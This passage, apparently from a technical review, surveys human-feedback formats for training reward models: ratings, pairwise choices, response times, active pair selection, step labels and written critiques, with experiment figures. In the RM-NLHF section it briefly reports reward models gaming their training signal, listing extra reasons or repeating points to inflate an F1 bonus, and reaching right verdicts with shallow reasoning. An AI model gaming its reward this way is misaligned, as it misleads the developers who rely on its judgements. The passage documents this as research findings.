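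In the NVIDIA data, the gap between two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference, but the same people gave the ratings and the preference in one sitting. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and preferences separately for answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. They turned each pair of 1-to-7 ratings into a choice, counting equal ratings as a tie, and compared it with a direct choice between the same answers. The two choices disagreed for 59% of the 500 pairs that people judged.

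Most of those disagreements involved a tie. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising with a seven-point scale. The formats produced opposite winners in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner.

People also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices was 63.1%. So changing the format may produce about as much disagreement as changing the judge. But people who compared answers and people who rated them did sometimes value different things. In one case, those comparing two answers preferred the denser one, while those rating them marked it down for its density.

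The researchers also trained one reward model on ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its choices between answers, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people chose the better answer directly, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they rated each answer instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

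The choice-trained model had more training data, since five answers to a prompt yield ten choices but only five ratings. The extra data can't explain why its lead disappeared under the other kind of evaluation, so a test that asks which of two answers is better may favour reward models trained on choices. RewardBench is such a test, which makes it more impressive that ratings did as well as choices in the NVIDIA experiment.

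### Six kinds of feedback without people

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared a wider range of formats by replacing the human judge with a program. They used ten simulated control tasks, mostly walking robots, in which the program knows the true reward and can calculate any kind of feedback from it:

- a rating from 1 to 10 for a short stretch of behaviour
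- a choice between two stretches
- a demonstration of expert behaviour
- a correction, which is a better version of a given stretch
- a description, which is a score for a whole cluster of similar situations and actions
- a choice between two such clusters.

The researchers trained each reward model on 10,000 stretches of 50 steps or on 10,000 clusters, then used it to train an agent. Descriptions and choices between clusters generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. At least one other feedback type matched or beat ordinary choices across the tasks. Descriptions were also less affected than ratings or choices when the researchers added errors to the feedback. Averaging the reward models from all six types worked as well as the best single type in one running task, but no better than the average type in a walking task.

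A simulation like this leaves out the time and effort a person would need to give the feedback. The program can score 10,000 clusters as easily as it can make 10,000 choices, and it gets each score by averaging the true rewards. A person would have to work out what the situations in a cluster have in common and how good they are on average. Demonstrations are also easy to get here because trained agents supply them, whereas in research an expert would have to run the experiment.

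The errors are also artificial, drawn at random from a bell curve each time, so they don't include fatigue or a shared preference for fluent writing. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise is simple and that they didn't test real people or language models. Their results give good reason to doubt that comparisons are inherently easier to learn from, but they can't help a developer decide how to use an expert's hour.

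### Inferring how strong a preference is

In the NVIDIA experiment, recording the strength of a preference improved results by up to 1.2 points, but people report strength unreliably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 judgements after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when testing their models.

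Response time might indicate the strength of a preference without an extra question. In a standard psychological model of decisions, people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the difference between the options is clear. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds response times into the training loss. On tests of image preferences, this method significantly outperformed methods that used only choices.

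But some people are slower than others, and some texts take longer to judge. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with this by comparing times only within similar groups. Their method works as follows:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups where the signal should mean roughly the same thing, such as all the comparisons by one annotator.
2. Write each comparison as a winner and a loser.
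3. Order the comparisons in each group from the strongest signal to the weakest, for instance from the fastest choice to the slowest. Add an artificial entry with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom.
4. Score both outputs in each comparison with the reward model, and subtract the loser's score from the winner's.
5. Treat these gaps as the scores in a Plackett-Luce model, and adjust the reward model so that the order from step 3 becomes more likely.

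Suppose an expert who has read four reports picks B over A in 2 minutes and D over C in 15. Training then pushes the score gap between B and A above the gap between D and C, and the artificial entry pushes both gaps above 0. The method uses only the order of the times, so a very long pause can affect the scores only by changing that order. If a group contains a single comparison, the penalty is the ordinary Bradley-Terry one, so developers can mix comparisons with and without times.

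In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues used response times to match the accuracy of ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. This didn't work on real data from 227 crowd workers who had judged pairs of chatbot answers, with four judgements per pair. One likely reason is that the workers also recorded categories and justifications, so the measured time included much more than the choice. The same problem would arise if an expert chose between two reports and then filled in a rubric, unless the software timed the choice separately.

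Using the stated strength of preference ("slight" or "clear") raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four workers raised it by 3.0 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But four people must judge every pair, so 70 pairs take 280 judgements, compared with 100 if one person judges each of 100 pairs. The single judgements would be noisier, but a developer could use the other 180 judgements on new pairs, and the experiment doesn't test that alternative.

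### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Developers usually pair outputs at random. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, propose a method called Swiss InfoGain, after the Swiss system in chess, where players meet opponents with similar results:

1. Give every output the same rating.
2. For every possible pair, use the ratings to estimate P, the chance that the first output wins, and calculate P × (1 − P). This is 0.25 for an even contest and close to 0 for a foregone conclusion.
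3. Ask about the pairs with the highest values, and drop those with values near 0.
4. Update each rating by adding K × (actual result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and K controls the size of the change.
5. Repeat until no informative pairs remain or the rounds run out.

(The published pseudocode omits the cut-off in step 3, so anyone using the method has to choose one.)

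In Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's simulation with 100 outputs, the method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. That was about 86% fewer than random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model, which needed more than 17,500 to do better, and about 83% fewer than repeatedly comparing every output with every other one, which took more than 15,000. Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability statistics, as it did with essays, but that isn't a problem here because the researchers checked the ratings against the outputs' true qualities.

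The saving probably wouldn't carry over to reward models, though. With 2,500 comparisons, each output appears in 50, whereas developers typically compare each output once. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos did not train a reward model on the results. The simulated judge also gives an independent answer every time, but an expert who remembers the reports would not.

Researchers disagree about whether labelers for reward models should focus on pairs of outputs that are close in quality. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that they should. Their method keeps a confidence interval for the difference in quality between the two outputs in each pair. If the whole interval is above zero, the winner is already clear, even if the interval is wide, so the method prioritizes pairs whose interval includes zero. On real preference data, it needed fewer labels than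 earlier methods.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found the opposite. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, used various rules to choose two of the answers, and asked another language model which was better. Their most successful rule for reward models, DeltaUCB, picks the two answers whose scores could plausibly differ most. It calculates this gap by adding a margin of uncertainty to one answer's predicted score and subtracting one from the other's. The table shows the results on RewardBench 2 after training on about 60,000 prompts.

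| Rule for choosing the pair | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 29.0 |
| Two answers that both seem likely to be the best | 51.4 |
| Random pair | 56.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 58.7 |
| Largest plausible gap | 62.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues explain that comparing two strong answers gives a noisy label, while comparing answers of very different quality gives a clear one. Their headline result, which uses one-sixth of the data, is for chatbots trained directly on the preferences. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection, a reduction of about a third. Random pairs also worked fairly well for reward models, which suggests that variety is useful in itself.

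A formula in Zhao and Jun's analysis helps explain the conflict. The information a comparison gives about a feature's weight is P × (1 − P) times the square of the difference in that feature, where P is the probability that the better report wins. Suppose two reports differ in only one feature, and each unit of it adds 1 to the score. With a difference of 0.5, the better report wins 62% of the time and the information is 0.06. With a difference of 2.4, the better report wins 92% of the time and the information reaches its maximum of 0.44. A fairly lopsided comparison can therefore give a reward model about seven times as much information as a near-tie between two similar reports.

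Near-ties are useful when the reports differ a lot in ways that cancel out. If one report has clean data and a clumsy analysis, and another has reworded test questions and an excellent analysis, the expert's choice shows whether clean data or good analysis matters more.

Most of these experiments use far more comparisons than experts could make. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) is an exception, with a test that used only 175 comparisons, selected from 1,000 prompts. Careful selection consistently produced better language models than the standard selection rules. However, a model judged the results, and the researchers used DPO instead of training a separate reward model. Even 175 comparisons would take 350 hours if each required two hours of reading.

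Software selects the pairs before anyone reads the reports, so selection takes none of the expert's time. But the software relies on a model's current assessment of the reports. If the model fails to detect the reworded test questions on page 14 of report A, the software can't identify a comparison with report B as one that would expose the error.

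## Training experiments with labels on steps and passages

A reward model trained on verdicts on whole outputs has to infer which parts of each output led to the verdict. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. It is the main argument for labelling steps or passages, and it should matter more for long outputs, which have more parts that could have affected the verdict.

The table shows the label that each step of an example ten-step argument gets under four conventions. The argument is about how often a chatbot makes false statements. Steps 1 to 6 are sound. Step 7 combines a 10% rate from 900 answers with a 30% rate from 100 answers by taking the midpoint, 20%. The correct overall rate is 12%. The calculations in steps 8 to 10 are correct but use the wrong figure, so the conclusion is wrong too.

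| Convention | Steps 1–6 | Step 7 | Steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole argument | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| First error, then stop | correct | incorrect | no label |
| Whatever depends on an error is also wrong | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Each step on its own merits | correct | incorrect | correct |

The first row marks six sound steps as wrong, but developers often train on verdicts this way, using the same target at every point in the output. The reward model can then learn that those steps are sound only from similar steps in arguments that succeed, which are rare on hard tasks. If each step has an independent 80% chance of being right, all ten are right only 11% of the time. A verdict then carries about 0.5 bits on average, because most verdicts are "wrong", while the position of the first error carries about 3.2 bits.

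### Step labels from people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on step labels, run at OpenAI. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions, one step per line, to competition problems from the MATH dataset, which were hard for models at the time. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps such as a poor suggestion that was technically valid. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, and had to pass a 30-question screening test.

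At first, labelers judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own. This was slow and repetitive and supplied only about 5% of the data. For the rest, they judged complete solutions and stopped at the first step they marked negative. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Labeling steps only up to the first error made the comparison with whole-solution verdicts fairer. Both formats give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues argue that the two formats also take similar human effort when nobody can look up the answer, because a labeler has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong.

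A **process reward model** is trained on step labels, and an **outcome reward model** is trained on final results. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying together the process model's probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06.

On 500 held-out problems, the process model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It clearly beat the outcome model, which did only slightly better than choosing the most common answer. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

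These two models had very different training data, though. The outcome model learned from about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, while the process model learned mostly from wrong solutions that its earlier versions had rated highly. For a controlled comparison, the researchers used the large process model in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. Step labels beat verdicts on whole solutions at every dataset size. This is good evidence for the credit-assignment argument, but no person gave any of those labels, so the experiment doesn't show how human errors or speed would change the result.

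The same caveat applies to the experiment's widely quoted gain from selecting solutions. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and 80% of those selected for labelling were wrong solutions that it had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues estimate that this made labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. Retraining the small model during data collection made the process unstable and brought no further gain. The method also relies on an answer key to identify the wrong solutions. Software could find research reports that a reward model rates highly, but an expert would have to read them to learn which ratings were wrong.

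#### When final results were almost enough

Six months earlier, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had found a much smaller advantage on primary-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Annotators marked the first major mistake, if any, in each of 1,560 solutions. Each reward model then helped choose among 96 solutions per problem.

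| Reward model | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The last column is very uncertain, because the figures for both reward models range from under 1% to over 6% depending on whether one rater or both had to see an error.

The process model also started from the finished outcome model, which had learned from 96 automatically checked solutions to each of about 7,000 problems. The experiment therefore measures what 1,560 hand-labelled solutions add to roughly 680,000 automatic verdicts. A developer working with research reports has no such supply, because an expert has to read each report to judge it.

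The outcome model also learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where faulty reasoning more often leads to a result that people rate highly. Lightman and colleagues think the two experiments are compatible, because their own results suggest that a small number of step labels performs about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and that step labels perform better when there are more of them.

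The agreement figures in the DeepMind experiment are more worrying for research. On training problems that the model usually got wrong, two annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. On solutions with a correct final answer, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound, but kappa was only 0.34. Kappa was low because most of those solutions were sound, and raters answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. An annotator who sees a wrong final answer knows there is a mistake to find, but a reader of report A has no such warning before page 14.

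### Three reward models for one answer

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied prose and matched the size of the labelled unit to the kind of error. Annotators read answers of about 100 words to factual questions, along with the relevant Wikipedia passages, and marked three kinds of error. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each kind.

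| Error | Unit | Agreement between two annotators | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

The researchers chose these units because annotators agreed reasonably well at that level, though they rarely marked exactly the same words. A reward model trained on ordinary preferences judged 57.2% of pairs correctly, and the completeness model judged 70.9% correctly, but on a different test. Software derived the completeness labels from the annotators' corrected answers, and such labels may be easier to predict than people's overall preferences.

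Fine-Grained RLHF rewards the language model at the end of each part or sentence of an answer, instead of only once at the end. The reward is +1 if the relevant reward model predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one, multiplied by a weight for that kind of error. The completeness model adds one score for the whole answer.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the placement of rewards matters, without new human labels. They used an existing toxicity detector to reward a language model either once per output or after each sentence, according to how much that sentence changed the toxicity score. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per output, and to 0.081 with a reward per sentence. The same detector scored the text in both cases, so the extra reduction came from the placement of the rewards rather than from better judgements.

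#### Six minutes for one answer or four

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, annotators took about six minutes per question both to mark errors and to give preferences. In that time they either marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers in six pairs, so marking took about four times as long per answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback takes no more time, which is true only per question.

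This evidence is still unusually helpful because both formats covered the same roughly 2,800 questions and took about 285 hours each. That is close to a comparison at equal hours, which the experiments with ratings and rankings lack. The language model trained on marked errors made fewer errors of fact and relevance than the preference-trained model. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%.

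For overall quality, however, annotators preferred the model trained on marked errors in 61 of 200 cases and the other model in 49, with the rest tied. That difference could easily be chance. The clear gains were on the three kinds of error the annotators had learned to look for.

The main advantage of preferences in this experiment was that annotators could cover four times as many outputs in the same time. Preferences would lose that advantage with reports that take an hour to read, which would strengthen the case for marking errors. However, annotators could check every fact in the Wikipedia passages on the spot, whereas checking a claim in a research report may mean reading the code or another paper.

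### Step labels without experts

Because human step labels are expensive, most developers of process reward models for mathematics have looked for automatic ones. The usual method, which became popular with a dataset called Math-Shepherd, samples continuations:

1. Cut a solution off after a given step.
2. Have a language model finish it several times, say eight.
3. Compare each final answer with the known correct one.
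4. Label the step from the results.

The 2026 paper *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* defines two ways to label a step using continuations from it. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. A hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. If one continuation in eight succeeds, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1.

Both versions measure whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. A model may later correct the false average in step 7, and the faulty step then gets a hard label of 1. It may also fail to finish a hard problem from a correct step. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most of this noise to the limits of the model that writes the continuations. According to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), steps that count as correct after only a few lucky continuations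 act like reversed labels and harm training.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset. They tested whether each trained model could find the first wrong step in a solution, or confirm that there was none, and whether it could pick the best of eight solutions. On the second test, taking the most common answer scored 66.2%.

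| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1 score) | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled continuations (their own) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even though there were less than a third as many samples as in the two larger datasets. The advantage was greatest on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, where training on human labels gave a score of 50.7, against 19.4 for the researchers' own sampled labels. The sampled labels did better on primary-school problems. The solutions in PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, came from a different language model, which may account for some of the difference.

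In the best-of-eight test, the order nearly reversed, and no reward model did better than choosing the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test counts only the final answer. A reward model is not penalized for accepting faulty steps that happen to lead to the right result, so the test does not measure the skill that step labels are supposed to teach. Zhang and colleagues also kept only the solutions where sampling and the judging model gave the same location for the error, which removed about 60% of the data. Training on the rest worked about as well as training on all the judging model's labels.

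This sampling requires a known answer to compare against. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that Math-Shepherd's labels need no human judgement of each step but still depend on the final target. Report A has no answer key. Even if it had one, sampling eight continuations from each of its five steps would mean finishing the research project 40 times. A language model can judge steps directly without these continuations, but an expert would still have to check whether its judgements of research were any good.

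### What it takes to find an error in a long piece of work

Mathematical proofs are closer to research than problems with numerical answers are, because a reader has to check the argument itself. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts label 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which had no simple answer to check. This took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. If the initial labeling and each review took equally long, one expert would need about 37 minutes per solution for each pass, even with an official solution to consult.

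The labels also showed that older process reward models transfer poorly to such work. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3 at finding first errors on an earlier test but 37.3 on this one. Weaker models tended to mark almost every step as correct.

AI agents carry out tasks by searching the web, running code and using other tools, and they leave a long log of their actions called a trace. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts examine 184 traces of failed tasks for the Who&When dataset. The experts looked for the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent 84.3 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per trace, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels.

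In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark every error in 148 traces, with its type, evidence and severity. They found an average of 5.7 errors per trace. A first pass took 30 minutes for a web research trace and 40 for a software trace, and four rounds of checking raised the total to almost two hours. That total doesn't include time spent checking information outside the trace.

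Reviewers changed only 5% to 6% of the labelled units, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But a reviewer who sees an existing label may accept a location they would not have chosen themselves. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), by other researchers, re-examined the dataset and found that annotators had placed related errors inconsistently, sometimes on the tool use and sometimes on the model's text.

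Independent labels give a better idea of how well people agree on where a task went wrong.

| Dataset | Kind of trace | Agreement on the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) | Simulated customer service | kappa 0.91 |
| *CodeTracer* (2026) | Coding | kappa 0.73 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Longer coding tasks | kappa 0.67 |
| *LongRCA Bench* (2026) | Mixed, 156 steps on average | 40% |

Annotators choosing among dozens of steps rarely agree by chance, so kappa is nearly the same as the plain percentage, and the rows are roughly comparable. The first three figures may overstate agreement. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* started from labels that language models had proposed, and *CodeTracer* used its own authors as annotators. Each of them also labelled all 15 attempts at the same task, which let them get to know the task and compare the attempts. Experts who label research reports could also save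 time by each labelling all the reports for the same task.

Agreement was lowest on the longest traces. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students looked for the earliest decisive error left uncorrected at the end of the task. Pairs of students chose steps within five of each other only half the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. In one trace, an agent planning a trip recorded the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but missed this one, so an annotator has to trace the wrong total back through all of those checks.

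People seem to agree more often on whether a task failed than on where it failed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed on the overall verdict in 89% to 99% of traces. This is another reason to collect an overall verdict alongside step labels.

Who&When, TRAIL and LongRCA Bench test whether software can find errors, and none of them used its human labels to train reward models. They provide evidence about the cost and consistency of step labels on long tasks, but not about how much a reward model would learn from those labels.

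### What counts as a step in a research report

Each of these projects had to decide what a step was. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line, and *StepWiser* (2025) divides reasoning into coherent chunks before judging them. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues note in *Annotrace* (2026) that existing annotation tools leave it unclear what the smallest unit of a trace should be. A research report could have five steps, one for each stage of the project, or 300, one for each claim.

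The number of labels affects a report's score in ways that depend on how developers combine them. Multiplying probabilities penalises length. A report with 100 steps, each 95% likely to be correct, scores 0.006, compared with 0.60 for a report with ten. Adding rewards, as in Fine-Grained RLHF, can have the opposite effect, because every extra sentence without an error adds another +1. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward model that penalised irrelevant text, the average answer grew from 102 words or word fragments to 179, mostly through text copied from the passages. When rewards are added, 50 sound paragraphs can also outweigh the contaminated test questions in report A.

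An alternative is to use the score of the worst step, but Lightman and colleagues found this slightly less effective in mathematics. In a report, a badly formatted table could then count as much as a false result unless the labels also recorded severity. TRAIL's annotators rated each error's impact as low, medium or high, and an expert who has just found a flaw could do the same in seconds.

Decisions may be better units to label than paragraphs. Report A's main flaw is the decision to build test questions from training questions. Its effects appear in the results, figures and conclusion, so an expert who labels paragraphs might mark any of them. If the expert instead asks which decision would have to change for the conclusion to hold, the flaw has one location. The Who&When experts asked the same question, and it has the same weakness here, because nobody reruns the project to check the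 answer.

Stopping at the first error also makes less sense for reports than for proofs. Everything after a mistake in a proof may be worthless, but a weak literature review on page 3 of a report doesn't invalidate the experiment on page 14. An expert who stopped on page 3 would save reading time but could miss the most serious flaw. If the expert has to finish the report anyway, leaving later flaws unlabelled saves almost no time.

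Some flaws aren't in any particular step or passage. Suppose a fifth report, E, measures how often the chatbot gives correct answers and presents this as a measure of honesty. A chatbot can be honest and mistaken, so the report measures the wrong thing, even though its data, training and statistics are sound. TRAIL has categories for misunderstanding a task and for drifting away from its goal, but its annotators still had to attach each error to one recorded action. If an expert marks the first paragraph of report E as wrong, the reward model may learn to penalize that paragraph's wording. If the expert marks every step as correct, the report gets a high score despite this flaw.

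Omissions cause the same problem, because annotators have no passage to mark when, for example, a control experiment is missing. Wu and colleagues dealt with omissions by having annotators label the whole answer, and the annotators judged 75% of the answers incomplete. A developer who had collected only labels on passages would have missed the omissions in all of those incomplete answers.

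## Training experiments with written critiques

A critique can describe flaws that have no particular location, such as report E's choice of the wrong measure. Developers then have to turn the critique into a training signal. They can do this with a generative reward model, because the model writes an assessment and software can check whether that assessment gives the expert's reasons.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

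Developers often train generative reward models by reinforcement learning on human choices. The model writes a critique of two outputs, then a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict matches the human's, regardless of the critique's quality.

Training a model only on whether its final answer is correct works well in mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number. But a verdict has only two possible values, so a guess is right half the time. Suppose a reward model finds the decisive reason in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses in the other 40. It gets 80 verdicts right, 20 of them by luck, and training reinforces the reasoning behind all 80. The model could learn to prefer report B to report A because B is shorter, and never learn to check the test questions.

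Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models judging chatbot answers reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each model's critique gave the same core reasons as a human's. Among correct verdicts, the share with a flawed critique was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a small reward model. The paper summarises this as 20–30%, but only Gemini's figure falls in that range. In one example, a model correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution, but it called both factually correct and praised the structure of the one it chose. The human had preferred that answer because the other contained historical errors.

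"Flawed" here means the critique had too little in common with the human's, so a valid reason the human didn't mention also counts as a flaw. To test the measure, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. The comparison with human critiques matched 45 of their labels, which suggests most of the flaws were real. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

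### How NVIDIA collected the critiques

The human critiques came from a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2025. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 6,400 annotators judged pairs of chatbot answers, mostly to prompts from real users. Annotators for science prompts needed a relevant degree, and those for coding prompts needed software engineering experience. They could search the web but not use language models.

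The procedure was much the same as for HelpSteer2-Preference, with three to five people judging each pair, but annotators now had to justify their choice in one or two sentences, up to 50 words in total. After the researchers removed pairs with large disagreements, 40,476 remained. The average response was 1,695 characters (roughly 280 words).

NVIDIA also collected longer comments on the same responses. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to write 2 to 10 sentences about each response, starting with how helpful it was. Annotators could look at both responses before finalising their comments, which kept them from being too harsh about minor problems. The researchers preferred to have comments from three people because different people may notice different faults even when they agree on how good a response is. This possibility is another reason not to treat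 every mismatch between two critiques as an error.

The two reward-model experiments below used only the short justifications, so a "human critique" in them is a sentence or two about a response that takes a minute or so to read.

### Rewarding reasons that match a person's

The method that Wang and colleagues built on these critiques, called RM-NLHF, rewards the reward model for its reasons as well as its verdict:

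1. The reward model writes eight assessments of the same pair, each with a critique and a verdict.
2. A wrong verdict earns 0, however good the critique is.
3. If the verdict is right, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini extracts the core points from the model's critique and from the human's. A core point is a reason strong enough to decide the choice by itself. If the human named a fatal error, only that error counts.
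4. GPT-5 mini counts the points that match. Two points match only if they make the same claim about the same response.
5. The overlap is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's points that match and R is the share of the human's points that the model found.
6. The reward is 1 + λ if F1 is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the reasons count.

Suppose an expert prefers report B because many of report A's test questions reword its training questions. That error is fatal, so the expert's critique has one core point. The reward model also picks B but gives three reasons: the reworded questions, B's shorter length and B's clearer graphs. P is 1/3 and R is 1, so F1 is exactly 0.5 and the model gets no bonus. If the model drops the remark about the graphs, F1 rises to 0.67 and it gets the bonus.

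An earlier version used only R, and the reward model learned to list as many reasons as it could. With F1, it learned late in training to repeat the same point, so the researchers had GPT-5 mini check for repetition first. Giving credit for good reasons behind wrong verdicts also lowered accuracy.

Penalising extra reasons can penalise correct ones, because the expert may have missed a flaw. If the reward model finds a second real flaw in report A, P falls just as it does for a remark about graphs. This matters more for a 30-page report, where one reader can easily overlook a flaw, than for a 280-word answer.

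GPT-5 mini judged 49% of the 49 hand-labelled critiques correctly without seeing a human critique, and 86% correctly when it had one for comparison. The sample is small, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

#### Filling in for missing critiques

Most preference pairs have no human critique. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have given. MetaRM takes the prompt, the two responses and the reward model's critique as input. It is trained on the pairs that have human critiques and supplies the bonus for correct verdicts on the rest. Because the reward model's critiques change during training, MetaRM has to be updated too. Stopping its updates before the main training began lowered scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

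The researchers also tried a simpler approach, rewarding both reasons and verdicts on one half of the HelpSteer3 pairs and only verdicts on the second half. This did worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. They attribute this to conflicting signals, since a shallow critique lowered the model's reward on the first half but not on the second. Using MetaRM on the second half raised the average score from 53.5% to 55.5% for one base model and from 61.7% to 63.6% for another. On data like the training set, this worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair.

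In the main experiment, about 36,000 of 164,000 pairs had human critiques. Wang and colleagues report that rewarding reasons raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven tests from 0.6158 to 0.6481. But the seven scores behind the second figure average 0.6344, so the gain was about 1.9 percentage points, not 3.2. The model improved on every test, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. Its critiques used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

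The effect on the policy was larger. Wang and colleagues trained one chatbot with this reward model and another with a reward model trained on verdicts alone. Four language models compared the chatbots' answers and on average preferred the first chatbot's 52% of the time and the second's 39%. The first chatbot's answers were also shorter, so the judges weren't just rewarding length.

Still, a small generative model may be the wrong choice. Several scalar reward models of about the same size did better on the seven tests, and the best averaged 68.7%. They had different base models and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of critiques.

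### Turning critiques into lists of points to check

RM-NLHF reduces each comparison of critiques to a yes or no. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that this wastes much of the detail in human critiques. Their method uses two helper models, one that lists the points a good critique should make and one that checks critiques against the list. Training works as follows:

1. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the ones in training, turns each human critique into a list of keypoints. Each keypoint is a specific claim about one of the two responses.
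2. The first helper learns to write such lists from the task and the two responses alone, without seeing the human critique.
3. The second helper learns to label each keypoint as matched, missing or incorrect in a given critique. Qwen3.7-Max supplies the labels it learns from.
4. The reward model writes eight assessments of a pair. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns 1 plus half of a score called Keypoint-F1.
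5. If all eight verdicts are wrong, the reward model revises one assessment using the keypoints and their labels, without being told which response the human preferred. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the original.
6. The first helper keeps learning throughout. It earns more for lists that give higher scores to assessments with right verdicts and, where a human critique exists, to critiques closer to the human's.

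Only the reward model remains in use after training.

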